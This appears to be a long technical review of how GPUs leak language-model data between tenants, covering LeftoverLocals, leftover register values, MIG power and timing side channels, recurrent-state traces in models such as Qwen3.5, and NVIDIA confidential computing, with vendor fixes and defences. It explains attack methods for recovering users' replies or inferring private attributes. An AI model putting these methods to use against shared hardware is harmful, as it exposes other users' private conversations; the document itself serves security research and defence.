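On CPUs, the operating system prevents this problem by ensuring that a program reads only zeros from memory it hasn't yet written to. GPUs managed their own memory without this guarantee, according to *Vulnerable GPU Memory Management* (2016).

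### Early findings on NVIDIA GPUs

In *CUDA Leaks*, Di Pietro, Lombardi and Villani (2013) demonstrated the problem on two NVIDIA cards, a Tesla C2050 for servers and a GeForce GT 640 for home computers. One of their programs wrote known values and another tried to read them. In GPU local memory, the second program recovered every value in the original order, as long as the first was still running. CUDA, NVIDIA's software for programming GPUs, cleared local memory when a program ended, but not when the GPU switched between two running programs.

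Data in main GPU memory leaked after the first program ended. If the second program requested the same amount of memory, it received all of the first one's data. On the GeForce, the second program could also read parts of main memory that the first was still using, by requesting more registers than the chip had. The GPU supplied the rest from memory that belonged to the first program.

Di Pietro and colleagues also searched main memory while another program repeatedly encrypted a text. They found the text or part of the encryption key in about 30% of attempts on the GeForce and 12% on the Tesla. *A Survey of Techniques for Improving Security of GPUs* (2018) describes later work in which resetting a GPU didn't remove old data, but a hard reboot did.

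NVIDIA seems to have fixed the problem in local memory since then. *LeftoverLocals* (Sorensen and Khlaaf, 2024) tested a GeForce RTX 4070 and found only zeros in its local memory. Sorensen and Khlaaf suggest that the earlier research may have made NVIDIA aware of such leaks. Their test didn't cover main GPU memory, so it doesn't show whether NVIDIA now clears that too.

### Why other GPUs kept old data

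Sorensen and Khlaaf, of the security company Trail of Bits, published their research on January 16, 2024. They found that some GPUs from AMD, Apple and Qualcomm still left one program's data in local memory, where the next program could read it. The flaw's identifier is CVE-2023-4969.

A correct GPU program fills its local memory before reading it, so clearing the memory first takes time without helping that program. GPU makers originally designed their products for graphics, where speed was critical and leaks had rarely caused serious harm. Sorensen and Khlaaf knew of no common security standard for how GPUs should handle sensitive data. Vulkan, a widely used interface for programming GPUs, is a partial exception because its rules require GPU makers to respect an operating system's guarantees that processes' memory stays separate.

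According to Sorensen and Khlaaf, a GPU usually finishes one program's kernel before it starts another program's. A language model runs many short kernels for each token, so the GPU may switch to another program and back many times during one reply. Each time the other program runs, it can read whatever the model's latest kernel left in local memory.

### Testing for leftovers

The test used two programs, a writer and a listener. The writer repeatedly filled the GPU's local memory with a known number, such as 123. The listener requested as much local memory as the GPU allowed and, without first writing to it, copied its contents to main memory. If the known number appeared in the copy, data had leaked from the writer to the listener.

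Sorensen and Khlaaf tested devices from seven GPU makers. They report 11 devices in the text but list 14 in the tables. The listener found the writer's number on three Apple devices, three AMD GPUs and two phones with Qualcomm chips. The listener also worked between Docker containers, which separate programs on one machine but don't clear the GPU's memory.

The amount of leaked data depends on the size of the GPU. The AMD Radeon RX 7900 XT, a large graphics card, has 84 compute units, each with 64 KB of local memory. One run of the listener could therefore copy about 5.5 MB.

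### From the last hidden state to the reply

The researchers then used the leak to read a language model's replies. In their demonstration, the victim used llama.cpp, a popular program for running models on personal computers, to run WizardLM-7B on the RX 7900 XT. WizardLM-7B is an open-weight model with seven billion weights.

The attacker must first learn which model the victim is using. GPU code often multiplies large matrices by copying small pieces of them into local memory, so the attacker can collect about 2.5 MB of weights and 2.5 MB of activations from each layer. Over the model's 33 layers, this gives about 80 MB of weights to compare with public models. Sorensen and Khlaaf assumed that this comparison would be easy and didn't report a test of it.

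The researchers put the total leak at about 181 MB per query. This is 33 times 5.5 MB, so it appears to cover one pass through the model, which produces one token. If so, each additional token in a reply would leak about another 181 MB.

The attacker needs only a tiny part of this data, the final hidden state, to read the reply, because multiplying it by the output matrix gives the scores for the next token. In the conference talk *LeftoverLocals*, Sorensen (2024) gives the matrix size as 32,001 × 4,096 and the hidden state's length as 4,096.

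The output matrix has about 131 million numbers, far too many for local memory. But the hidden state takes only 16 KiB if each number has four bytes. (Trail of Bits gives 4 KB, which is closer to the count of numbers, 4,096, than to their size in bytes.) The GPU needs the whole hidden state to calculate each token's score, so fast code often keeps a copy in local memory. The attacker can take that copy, get the output matrix from the public model and multiply the two to reproduce the scores.

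Suppose a toy model has a three-word vocabulary and a final hidden state of (2, 1). To compute each word's score, the attacker multiplies the word's two weights by the corresponding numbers in the hidden state and adds the results. The last column shows the scores if the attacker gets a damaged copy of the hidden state, (1, 2).

| Word | Weights | Score from (2, 1) | Score from (1, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
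| Google | (3, 1) | **7** | 5 |
| Facebook | (2, 2) | 6 | **6** |
| banana | (−1, 1) | −1 | 1 |

The attacker gets "Google" from the correct copy but "Facebook" from the damaged one, because words with related meanings tend to have similar weights. In the real demonstration, the attacker's text similarly included "Facebook" by mistake in a passage that named other technology companies.

### Errors and limits of the demonstration

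The recovered text had other errors. Tokens were missing when the GPU didn't run the listener immediately after the output layer. If the listener ran twice before the model produced its next token, the attacker got the same token twice. The attacker also sometimes mistook other data for the final hidden state, which produced a meaningless token. Sorensen and Khlaaf say the text was accurate enough for the reply to be understood, but they don't give an error rate.

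If the victim's software picks tokens at random according to their scores, the user doesn't always see the highest-scoring token, which adds another source of error.

The researchers also changed the victim's software. The original llama.cpp code left partial sums in local memory instead of the whole hidden state, so they replaced its matrix-vector multiplication with a more typical method. They write that a more complicated calculation could have worked with the original code, but they didn't demonstrate this. The experiment therefore shows that the GPU leaked enough data to reconstruct a reply, but not that an attacker could reconstruct one from an unmodified copy of llama.cpp.

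The LeftoverLocals attack recovered the model's replies but not the prompts. The leaked fragments of earlier layers also contain activations from the prompt, which an attacker might be able to match with candidate tokens. Matching fragments would be harder than matching complete hidden states.

The attacker must run a program on the same GPU while the victim is using the model. This doesn't require administrator rights, and the program can be very short. A web page couldn't read the leftover data in the researchers' tests, because WebGPU, the browser's interface to the GPU, clears local memory before giving pages access to it.

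Trail of Bits demonstrated LeftoverLocals in a laboratory and doesn't report any real attacks, but a victim would have little chance of noticing one because GPUs don't log when a program reads memory it hasn't written to.

### What the GPU makers did

Trail of Bits' *LeftoverLocals* (2024) lists the makers' responses up to the day of publication. AMD's entry in the table comes from a later security bulletin, AMD-SB-6010, which AMD last revised in July 2025.

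| Maker | Response | Date of information |
|---|---|---|
| AMD | Offers a mode that clears memory between processes, off by default | July 2025 |
| Apple | Said that its A17 and M3 chips contain fixes. An older iPad also seemed to have a fix, but an M2 MacBook Air still leaked | January 2024 |
| Qualcomm | Fixed some devices with firmware version 2.07. Others may still have leaked | January 2024 |
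| Imagination | Released a fix to device makers in December 2023 | January 2024 |
| NVIDIA | Said that its devices were not affected | January 2024 |
| Arm | Said that its devices were not affected | January 2024 |
| Intel | Did not reply. The researchers found only zeros on its hardware | January 2024 |

The Imagination device that the researchers tested also returned only zeros, but Google found the leak on other Imagination devices. A clean result on one device doesn't show that all of a maker's devices are free of the leak. This applies to NVIDIA too, because the researchers tested only one of its cards, a consumer model. NVIDIA's statement covers its other devices, but it isn't an independent test.

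AMD's security bulletin *GPU Memory Leaks* lists fixes for data-centre accelerators as well as graphics cards. For programs that share one operating system, the MI300A and MI300X need version 6.2.4 of ROCm, AMD's software for GPU computing, and the MI210 and MI250 need version 6.3.1. AMD lists separate updates for virtual machines that share an MI210 or MI300X. In July 2025, AMD had not yet released the Windows fix for its older Radeon RX 5000 and 6000 graphics cards. It planned to do so that October, 21 months after Trail of Bits published the flaw.

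AMD's update protects a server only if an administrator also turns on the new mode. Two servers with the same GPU and software version can therefore differ in whether they leak data.

### Why AMD's mode runs one process at a time

AMD's mode also stops processes from running in parallel on the GPU. If two programs ran at once and one finished with a compute unit, the GPU could give that unit to the other program before anything had cleared the unit's local memory. When only one program runs at a time, the driver can clear the whole GPU before the next one starts.

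An earlier attempt to clear local memory on AMD GPUs failed. Mesa, a set of open-source graphics drivers, cleared the memory with a separate kernel after a program's kernel had finished, so an attacker's kernel could run between the two and read the data. Trail of Bits explains that the GPU has to treat the calculation and the clearing as one step that no other kernel can interrupt.

*AMDGPU Process Isolation*, in the Linux kernel documentation, describes how AMD's isolation mode works on Linux. The driver gives each process exclusive use of the GPU in turn and runs a small program, the cleaner shader, that clears local memory and registers between jobs. Administrators can turn the mode on for individual GPU partitions. They can also run the cleaner by hand, for example after one user logs out and before another logs in.

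### Leftovers in registers

AMD's cleaner covers registers because they can leak too. In *Whispering Pixels*, Pustelnik, Sass and Seifert (2024) found old values in the registers of GPUs from Apple, Qualcomm and NVIDIA (an RTX 2070). The NVIDIA result suggests that even when a maker's GPUs clear local memory, they may leave data elsewhere on the chip.

On the Apple and Qualcomm GPUs, a new program could read any value an earlier program had left in a register. On the NVIDIA card, it could read only values the earlier program had also written to main memory. Those values still included a neural network's activations, because PyTorch and tinygrad, the two AI frameworks the researchers examined, run each layer as a separate kernel and pass results between layers through main memory.

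The researchers demonstrated this with GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. For each token, GPT-2 first adds a vector for the token itself to a vector for its position in the text. With 50,257 tokens and 1,024 positions, only about 51 million sums are possible. The researchers looked for groups of 16 leaked numbers that matched part of one of these sums, which let them identify both the token and its position.

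This took about 22.5 seconds per token, or 11 minutes for 30 tokens. The researchers report that they never missed or misidentified a token. The method can recover both prompts and replies, because the model processes each token of its reply as input for the next.

Pustelnik and colleagues argue that the attack would also work on much larger models, since its difficulty doesn't depend on the number of layers. A model such as Qwen3-8B adds position information later, inside attention, so an attacker would have only one candidate vector to check for each vocabulary entry. However, the attacker would have to find the order of the tokens in some other way.

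The attack is harder to carry out than LeftoverLocals. The attacker has to edit the GPU program's machine code by hand, because ordinary compilers don't produce programs that read old register values. The attacker also can't choose which part of the GPU runs the program, and has to separate the model's data from whatever else the GPU is processing.

All three makers reproduced the problem and told the researchers they were working on fixes. AMD's GPUs weren't in the study, but AMD's *Uninitialized GPU Register Access* gives the problem its own identifier, CVE-2024-21969, and recommends the same optional mode as for LeftoverLocals.

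### What this means for hosted models

Most customers of a hosted model can send it text but can't run their own programs on its GPUs, so they can't use LeftoverLocals against each other, even if the GPU never clears its memory. Clearing memory between processes wouldn't prevent a single serving engine from mixing up customers' data.

The risk is greater when an operator lets several tenants run their own code on one GPU. Pustelnik and colleagues note that Google's Kubernetes service allows up to 48 tenants to share a GPU. Sorensen said in his talk that AWS and Azure don't share a GPU between customers. However, Trail of Bits says it had no conclusive evidence about cloud systems, because providers publish few details about them. University clusters, company workstations and smaller cloud services may have different rules.

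If NVIDIA's statement is correct for its data-centre GPUs, LeftoverLocals does not affect many hosted services. The researchers demonstrated the leak on AMD's consumer GPUs, not on its Instinct accelerators, but AMD lists fixes for several Instinct models. According to Phoronix's *AMD Implementing Process Isolation Support For Their GPU/Accelerator Driver*, AMD's first Linux patches for the new mode were for Instinct hardware. An operator should therefore assume that a shared Instinct accelerator can leak until the mode has been turned on and tested.

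A busy server would also be harder to attack than the one in the demonstration. That server was processing one conversation, so its output layer received only one hidden state. If Qwen3-8B processes 32 requests together, their final hidden states take up 256 KiB, four times the local memory of a compute unit on the RX 7900 XT. The attacker would probably get pieces of several users' vectors and have to work out which belonged together.

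Keeping the model's weights secret would also help, though an attacker who can send requests to the model might be able to train an inverter on the hidden states from their own conversations.

When tenants use a whole GPU one after another, a different risk is data left in main GPU memory. Main memory can hold gigabytes of KV cache, while local memory holds only a few megabytes from the last kernels that ran. The 2013 study recovered data from main memory after a program had ended, so the operator should check that something clears this memory before the next tenant arrives. Staff can test this by filling the memory with a known pattern, ending the program and looking for the pattern from a new program.

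Two more recent studies found other kinds of leaks. *PAGE404* (2026) describes a way to spy on programs in other partitions of an NVIDIA GPU through shared hardware that counts memory accesses, which doesn't involve leftover data. *The Illusion of Local Privacy* (2026) found leftover data in host memory rather than GPU memory. The researchers ran Qwen3.5-9B partly on a GPU and put unique markers in the prompts. They recovered nine markers from host memory immediately after one request. After two more requests in the same process, they recovered all sixteen they had used.

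Readable copies of the same prompts can remain elsewhere on the machine after the GPU is cleared. Reading them requires access to the server's memory, which another tenant on the GPU wouldn't normally have.

### What clearing memory costs

Di Pietro and colleagues found that clearing local memory at the end of a kernel added 0.27 milliseconds on the Tesla and 1.66 on the GeForce, however much memory the kernel had used. They considered this delay too small to matter, but a language model runs many kernels for each token. If the Tesla's delay applied once in each of 33 layers, it would add about 9 milliseconds per token, which users of a fast service might notice.

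Newer GPUs should be able to do this much faster, because all compute units can clear their own memory at the same time. If a unit writes 128 bytes per clock cycle and runs at 2 GHz, it can clear 64 KB in about a quarter of a microsecond. Starting a separate clearing program would probably take longer than the clearing itself.

The driver also doesn't need to clear the GPU between two kernels from the same program. König's *drm/amdgpu* describes a change to AMD's Linux driver, which had run the cleaner for every job in the new mode. After the change, the driver ran it only for the first job that each client submits.

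For main GPU memory, Di Pietro and colleagues found that the time needed to clear it rose in proportion to the amount cleared. Even at top speed, an H100 would need 24 milliseconds to clear all 80 GB. This would be far too slow to do after every token, but the delay would hardly matter when one tenant replaces another.

AMD expects its mode to slow GPUs down mainly because processes must run one at a time. If a small job needs only 20 of a GPU's 84 compute units, the other 64 stay idle until it finishes, even if another process could use them. The slowdown depends on how many processes would otherwise run together. An operator who already gives each GPU to a single engine would lose very little performance by turning the mode on, but would also gain little until another tenant uses the GPU.

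Without help from the GPU's maker, programmers can make each kernel clear its local memory before it ends. This is difficult because much of the relevant code is in libraries the operator didn't write. The compiler may also remove the clearing instructions, since the program never reads the zeros they write. Most operators would find it simpler to keep tenants who distrust each other on separate GPUs.

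## Partitioned GPUs and power readings

NVIDIA's MIG can divide one GPU into as many as seven hardware partitions, called instances. The instances still share some parts of the GPU, and researchers have learned about a program in one instance by measuring those parts.

These measurements are called side channels. The observer records something like a delay or a change in power and infers what a neighbour's program was doing, without copying the neighbour's memory.

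### What MIG divides and what stays shared

NVIDIA describes each instance as "fully isolated". According to its documentation, each instance has its own processing units, cache and memory, as well as separate address lines to main GPU memory and separate ports on the crossbar, the on-chip network that connects processing units to memory.

Gu, Levine and colleagues, in *Behind Bars*, tested the division of the L2 cache on an H100. Most cache attacks work by pushing another program's data out of the cache, and they confirmed that a program in one instance can't do this to another instance's data. But they found that the instances still affected each other through memory barriers, operations that make a GPU finish earlier memory accesses before it starts later ones. On the H100, starting a kernel triggers a barrier, which slightly delays certain reads in the other instances. A single run of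 the small model GPT-Neo 1.3B starts about 19,000 kernels, so a program in another instance can follow the timing of these starts by measuring how long its own reads take.

Other parts are shared too:

| Shared part | What a neighbour could learn from it |
|---|---|
| Power and temperature sensors | How hard the whole GPU is working |
| PCIe link between the GPU and the host | How much data is moving |
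| GPU driver, when tenants run in containers on one host | When another tenant's program calls the driver |
| Page-migration counters on the GH200 | Whether another program is using host memory |
| Last-level TLB, which stores recent address translations | When another program's memory use displaces stored translations |

The GH200 combines a CPU and a GPU, and it uses counters to determine when to move data from host memory to the GPU. *PAGE404* exploits these counters and the shared driver. The survey *Confidential Computing on Heterogeneous CPU-GPU Systems* (2024) reports that MIG doesn't divide the last-level TLB.

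### Why a recurrent state keeps old text

Fu and colleagues looked for traces of a user's private text in power readings. They studied models with a recurrent state, which can keep such traces while the model processes later, public text.

In Qwen3.5's Gated DeltaNet layers, the state of one head is a matrix S. Each new token has a key k and a value v, and changes the matrix to

S′ = α(I − βkkᵀ)S + βkvᵀ.

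I is the identity matrix. The number α makes the old contents fade, and β controls how strongly the layer writes the new token. The term with kkᵀ removes some of what the matrix already holds under a similar key. To read the state, the layer multiplies it by the current token's query.

Suppose that in a toy layer each key is two numbers and each value is a single number, with α = 0.9 and β = 1. Two users, Anna and Ben, each first send a private fact with the key (1, 0). The fact's value is 5 for Anna and 2 for Ben. Both then send the same public word, with the key (0.6, 0.8) and the value 1.

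| | Anna's state | Ben's state |
|---|---|---|
| After the private fact | (5, 0) | (2, 0) |
| After the public word | (3.48, −1.36) | (1.75, −0.06) |

Neither private value is visible any more, but the two states still differ, so an observer with examples of both kinds of history could learn to tell them apart.

Later tokens usually shrink the difference, at a rate that depends on α and on how much the keys overlap. With α = 0.999 and keys that don't overlap, 37% of the difference would remain after 1,000 tokens. The model learns during training how to set α and β for each token, so it can keep some information much longer than the rest.

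The traces last only as long as the service carries the state forward. If the service starts again from text that omits the private fact, the new state won't contain that fact.

### What a small part of the state reveals

Fu and colleagues gave each invented person one of four private conditions, one of four secret words, and rules for how the model should answer three commands. In each experiment, they trained a predictor on histories with known answers and tested it on people who weren't in its training data.

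The observer saw 8,192 numbers from the recurrent state of Qwen3.5-2B, or 0.17% of the total. It didn't even see their exact values. Fu and colleagues converted each one to an eight-bit code and revealed only how many of the bits were ones. They tested 128 people in each of two runs:

| What the observer predicted | Correct, run 1 | Correct, run 2 | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private condition | 83.6% | 89.1% | 25% |
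| Secret word | 43.0% | 33.6% | 25% |
| Both private facts | 36.7% | 29.7% | 6.25% |
| One response rule, depending on the command | 35.2–50.0% | 40.6–47.7% | 25% |
| All three response rules | 7.8% | 10.2% | 1.6% |

The condition was easy to predict, but the secret word often wasn't. Choosing among four known words is also much easier than recovering an unknown password.

Noise made the predictions less accurate but not useless. On another small model, Granite-4.0-H-350M, the observer identified the condition 69% and 83% of the time in two runs without noise. Noise with a standard deviation of one bit lowered this to about 49–55%, and doubling the noise lowered it to about 37–42%.

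Fu and colleagues also tried to predict personal attributes, using comments by 300 synthetic authors from a public dataset. The predictor estimated an author's age from 8,192 exact values in Qwen's state with an average error of 6.56 years, compared with 11.30 years for always guessing the median age in the training data. It also beat its baselines for sex, relationship status and education. Real people's comments might contain weaker clues than synthetic ones, and the experiment doesn't measure that difference.

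Qwen3.5-2B also has six attention layers with an ordinary KV cache. Fu and colleagues left that cache out to measure the recurrent state on its own, but someone who copied a whole saved session would get both.

### After the conversation moves on

To test how long the traces last, Fu and colleagues trained a predictor on Qwen's state at the start of a conversation and applied it, unchanged, after up to 24 turns about public topics. For the control histories, they kept the same public conversation but replaced the private condition and removed the response rules.

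After 24 turns, the predictor correctly predicted the original condition for 42.2% of people, compared with 21.1% for the controls, and the original response rule for 45.3%, compared with 25.8%. The public conversation alone therefore can't explain the result. But the turns were short, and a whole history had fewer than 950 tokens. A conversation of many thousands of tokens might leave weaker traces.

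A predictor can find information that the model never uses. To check for this, Fu and colleagues took pairs of histories that had the same public text but different response rules. They replaced the first history's recurrent state with the second's, kept the first's KV cache, and asked the question that the rules covered.

The transplant moved the model's scores towards the other history's answer in all 384 pairs. The average shift was 1.81, which multiplies the odds of that answer over the original by about six. Copying a history's own state back into it caused no change. After 24 public turns, the average shift was still 1.59. These figures measure the model's preference between two answers, not how often its reply changed.

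### Power traces from a test board

Fu and colleagues next asked whether the power a chip uses while reading a recurrent state could reveal private facts. They programmed a CW305, a circuit board for security research, to do part of the calculation for one Gated DeltaNet head. The board isn't a GPU, and it ran at only 10 MHz.

Changing the bits inside a chip takes energy, so two calculations with the same steps can use slightly different amounts of power if their numbers differ. In the stricter version of the test, the board ran the same steps for everyone and multiplied each person's state by the same numbers, so only the private state changed. In the control, the board read a public state instead.

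| What the observer predicted for 64 unseen people | Correct from power traces | Correct in the control |
|---|---|---|
| Private condition | 49 | 18 |
| Secret word | 42 | 15 |
| Both | 33 | 5 |

Guessing would be correct for about 16 people on each fact and four on both. So a chip that always takes the same steps can still leak the numbers it processes.

The attacker needs physical access to the device and many measurements. The test used 6,400 power recordings per person, including controls, and each recording contained many repetitions of the same calculation. A running model normally changes its state with every token, so an attacker would find it hard to repeat the same read that many times.

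### Inferring age from an A100's power draw

The last experiment used only an A100's own readings of its total power draw and needed no probes. Fu and colleagues used the readings to estimate the ages of synthetic authors whose comments a model in one MIG instance had processed earlier.

The model was Granite-4.0-H-Tiny, which has a recurrent state and uses mixture-of-experts layers. In each of its 40 layers, a router picks six experts for every token. The recurrent state influences the router, so the same public word can go to different experts for two users with different private histories.

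The attacker's request combines the target's saved session with 15 copies of a session whose text is public. Suppose the copies use experts 1 to 6 in some layer, while the target uses experts 1, 2, 3, 7, 8 and 9. The GPU then runs nine experts instead of six, and the batch takes longer. The GPU's power draw falls when the work ends, so the attacker can read the duration from the power curve. The difference in duration averaged about 1.1 seconds in a validation test that repeated the work many times.

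The attacker compares the target with four public sessions and gets four measurements, which a predictor uses to estimate the author's age. Fu and colleagues tested two versions of the attack on the same 60 authors. In one, only the recurrent state came from the private text, and a separate process took the power readings. In the other, the service had saved the whole session, including the KV cache, and one ordinary account both sent the public requests and took the power readings.

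| Source of the estimate | Average error, recurrent state only | Average error, whole session |
|---|---|---|
| Median age in the training data | 11.33 years | 11.33 years |
| Control batches without the target | 11.35 years | 11.02 years |
| Power readings | 7.78 years | 9.64 years |
| The router's actual choices | 7.56 years | 8.32 years |

Age estimates made from the ordinary account were therefore only 1.7 years more accurate than guessing the median. If the power readings contained no information about age, chance would produce an improvement that large about 2.5% of the time. The evidence that recurrent state affects the power curve is much stronger than the evidence that someone with an ordinary account can infer a person's age from it.

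The attack also had several conditions:

- The attacker knew the model and had labelled histories from other authors to train the predictor.
- The service had kept the target's session and gave the attacker a handle, an identifier that let it add text to that session without reading it.
- The attacker could repeat the same public requests, which took more than five minutes per author.
- The attacker could calibrate the measurements on 24 other authors during the same session.
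- The attacker could read the whole GPU's power draw dozens of times per second, with little other work on the GPU.

The handle is the least realistic condition for an ordinary chat service, where customers shouldn't be able to add text to each other's conversations. An attacker who could do that and see the replies could ask the model about the user. Fu and colleagues' service returned no replies, so the attacker had to rely on the power readings.

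The age attack ran from an account on the host. In a separate test, an unprivileged program in a container with access to only one small MIG instance could also read the whole GPU's power. A MIG tenant on that machine could therefore get the readings the attack needs, but Fu and colleagues didn't run the attack from inside an instance.

They tested only models they ran themselves, not any commercial service. Their results don't show that any provider saves recurrent states between sessions, grants such handles or lets its customers read a shared GPU's power draw. A busy service would also mix the target's work with unrelated requests, which would make the timing harder to interpret.

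### Which model runs, and what a user wrote

Most research on shared GPUs identifies models or workloads instead of users' text. *Energon* (Chaudhuri, Shukla and colleagues, 2025) trained a classifier on two minutes of power and temperature readings from an A40. The classifier identified a language model's family with 89% average accuracy. The study was aimed at partitioned GPUs, but the A40 doesn't support MIG, so it used other processes on the same card to represent neighbouring tenants.

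Fu and colleagues summarise two other methods. In *Veiled Pathways*, an attacker in another MIG instance identified the victim's language model from traffic on the shared PCIe link. *GhostAccess* identified workloads with more than 99% accuracy from traces that GPU programs leave in the CPU's cache.

Gu and colleagues used the delays from memory barriers to identify which of 20 models was running on an H100, with an average F1 score of 94.3. For GPT-Neo 1.3B, they also determined the exact number of tokens in 97.4% of replies that were 30 to 100 tokens long. This precision requires the model to handle one request at a time. The attack on models failed on the older A100, where starting a kernel doesn't trigger a barrier.

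*PAGE404* reports an average error of 4.6 tokens in estimating how much text a model had processed. NVIDIA told the researchers that it doesn't consider this a security issue, because the leak is coarse and untrusted tenants don't share NVLink, its high-speed connection between chips. The researchers replied that their attack doesn't require tenants to share that connection.

An attacker who identifies the model mainly harms the operator, who may want to keep a private model's design secret. The operator loses little if the model is a well-known public one. The attacker can learn slightly more about the user from the number of tokens. For example, a long prompt with a short reply suggests that the user asked for a summary, but doesn't reveal what they wanted summarised.

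Some services choose a model according to the user's question, so identifying the model gives a clue about the subject. Fu and colleagues' attack requires knowing which model is running, so an attacker could identify the model first and then use a predictor trained for it. But their age estimates fall far short of recovering a prompt, and none of these studies reconstructed a user's text from another partition.

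### Limiting what neighbours can learn

The simplest defence against the power attacks is to stop tenants from reading the sensors. According to Chaudhuri and colleagues, NVIDIA responded to their report by recommending that operators disable telemetry for security-sensitive uses such as MIG and confidential computing. Linux similarly restricted access to CPU power readings after researchers used them to recover encryption keys.

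Operators still need the readings to find faults and prevent overheating. Chaudhuri and colleagues suggest letting administrators read the sensors but showing tenants only general figures, such as memory use. Operators should test this restriction from inside a tenant's container, because Fu and colleagues' test shows that MIG alone may not enforce it. They should also check that no monitoring exporter publishes the same readings on the network. If tenants must have power figures, averaging them over several minutes would hide differences of about one second.

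Restricting telemetry doesn't stop attacks that time memory reads or compete for counters. Gu and colleagues suggest that a tenant could rent a second instance and trigger random barriers there to obscure its activity. The tenant could also combine many short kernels into fewer long ones, but this would take a lot of engineering work.

A service that saves recurrent states should protect them as carefully as the prompts they came from. Fu and colleagues recommend clearing or recomputing the state when a session ends. If a user deletes one fact from a saved conversation, the service has to rebuild the state from the remaining text. Rebuilding takes processing time, but clearing takes little. The full recurrent state of Qwen3.5-2B has about 4.7 million numbers, or 9.4 MB at two bytes each. Clearing doesn't protect an active session, so the service must also ensure that only the session's owner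 can add requests to it.

An operator can assign sensitive tenants whole GPUs instead of MIG partitions. Each tenant then has its own power sensor, L2 cache and address-translation hardware, but the operator could need up to seven times as many GPUs. Tenants on the same machine may still share a driver, the host's CPU and the links between GPUs, and *NVBleed* (2025) describes side-channel attacks through those links. A tenant that needs stronger separation would have to rent the whole machine.

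## Confidential GPUs and Apple's Private Cloud Compute

A tenant that rents a whole machine doesn't share it with other tenants, but the company that owns the machine can still read its memory. Confidential computing aims to prevent this by running programs in memory that the machine's administrators can't read. It also uses attestation to show customers which software is running before they send any data.

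NVIDIA has offered confidential computing since its Hopper generation of GPUs, which includes the H100 and H200, and other companies build services on it. Apple's Private Cloud Compute is a complete service that handles AI requests too demanding for an iPhone or a Mac. It relies on strict rules about what the server software may do.

### From a protected virtual machine to a protected GPU

NVIDIA's design runs the inference engine inside a confidential virtual machine. A CPU with Intel's TDX or AMD's SEV-SNP encrypts this machine's memory with a key that the host's software never receives. According to *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025), the host assigns each GPU to only one virtual machine, so separate tenants don't share a GPU.

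An administrator then switches the GPU to confidential mode and resets it. The GPU loads only firmware that NVIDIA has signed. NVIDIA's driver, which runs inside the virtual machine, next agrees on a shared secret with the GPU. The driver and the GPU derive separate keys from this secret for different kinds of traffic. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) lists 44 such keys for an H100.

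A verifier checks that the GPU is genuine before any program uses it. NVIDIA puts a unique secret key into each GPU at the factory. That key certifies a second key, which the GPU uses to sign a report containing 64 hashes of its firmware and settings. The verifier checks the signature, uses an NVIDIA service to confirm that the certificates are still valid, and compares the hashes with the values NVIDIA publishes. The CPU signs a similar report about the virtual machine. A model's owner can wait for both checks to pass before sending the key that decrypts the weights.

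Because the GPU can't read the virtual machine's private memory directly, the driver encrypts a prompt's token IDs and places them in a bounce buffer, a region of ordinary host memory that both sides can reach. The GPU copies the encrypted data into its own memory and decrypts it there. Results return the same way. Each message carries a tag that reveals any change, and both sides count messages so they can detect an old one that an attacker resends.

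Activations stay in a protected region of the GPU's main memory. A firewall stops the host from reading this region, and the processing units that use it can't write anywhere else. The engines that copy data out of the region encrypt it first.

The firewall also hides most of the GPU's control registers from the host. Gu and colleagues read every register address they could reach on an H100, about 4.2 million. With confidential mode off, 7.94% returned a value other than zero or an error code, compared with 0.02% (1,042 addresses) with it on. NVIDIA doesn't publish what most of these registers do, so outsiders can't tell whether the remaining ones are harmless.

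Confidential mode turns off the GPU's performance counters and JTAG, an interface for debugging chips. It also limits the server's remote-management controller to basic information about the card's health. Asad and Grunseid (2026) found in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* that NVIDIA's profiler stopped tracing GPU activity in this mode. They could still record the GPU's power draw, so operators must restrict power readings separately.

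Developers who need the counters can use a mode that keeps the encryption but turns the counters back on. The attestation report shows when a GPU is in this mode, and a verifier should not approve that GPU for customers' requests.

When a tenant leaves, a reset deletes the session keys and clears the GPU's memory and registers before anyone else can use them. The driver also clears memory pages that a running program frees. But neither kind of clearing happens when an engine reuses a cache block for another user's request.

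### Which memory the hardware encrypts

Some of this memory is encrypted, and some holds unencrypted data behind a firewall. Someone who can attach a probe to the hardware might be able to read the unencrypted data.

| Location | Hopper (H100, H200) | Blackwell (B200, B300) |
|---|---|---|
| The virtual machine's memory | Encrypted | Encrypted |
| Link between CPU and GPU | Encrypted | Encrypted |
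| Main GPU memory | Readable, behind a firewall | Behind a firewall, encryption unclear |
| Registers and GPU local memory | Readable, behind a firewall | Readable, behind a firewall |
| NVLink between GPUs | Not encrypted in NVIDIA's eight-GPU mode | Encrypted |

An H100's main memory chips are in the same package as the processor. To read them directly, an attacker would have to open the package and probe the connections inside, which would probably damage the GPU. NVIDIA doesn't claim to stop this kind of attack.

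Published accounts of Blackwell differ on memory encryption. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) reports that the B100 encrypts its main memory. Nertney and Mandakolathur describe NVLink encryption as Blackwell's improvement for multi-GPU servers, and mention keys for GPU memory only in passing. A customer who needs encrypted GPU memory should confirm this with NVIDIA.

NVIDIA claims a single protected domain for Rubin, its next generation, covering 72 GPUs, 36 CPUs and the links between them. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* says this domain protects memory and registers, but that is a product claim, not an independent test.

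### What the host can still observe

Gu and colleagues also looked for information left unencrypted on an H100. When the driver sends a command to the GPU's control processor, it encrypts the contents but leaves the message headers and queue positions readable. Someone who controls the host could see when commands are sent and answered, and could also change the queue positions, which might make the GPU skip, repeat or reorder commands.

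The time a transfer takes can reveal its size. Transfers of 8 to 256 bytes through the control processor all took about the same time, but those of 4,096 bytes took noticeably longer.

The commands that clear freed memory are signed, so an attacker can't change them unnoticed, but they aren't encrypted. The signal that reports when clearing has finished has no protection. An attacker could watch when the driver clears memory and tamper with that signal.

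None of this gave Gu and colleagues a prompt or an activation. But they couldn't check the path that matters most for a language model, because the CUDA software that sends user data, weights and kernels to the GPU is closed source. They concluded only that the software should encrypt this data. They reported their findings to NVIDIA.

### How much slower models run

*Confidential LLM Inference* measured 4–8% lower throughput on an H100 in confidential mode, with the smallest losses for large batches and long inputs. *EnclaveX* (2026) found the same pattern on an H200. In *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026), the loss was fairly stable, but the larger of two models reached its limit with fewer simultaneous requests than in normal mode.

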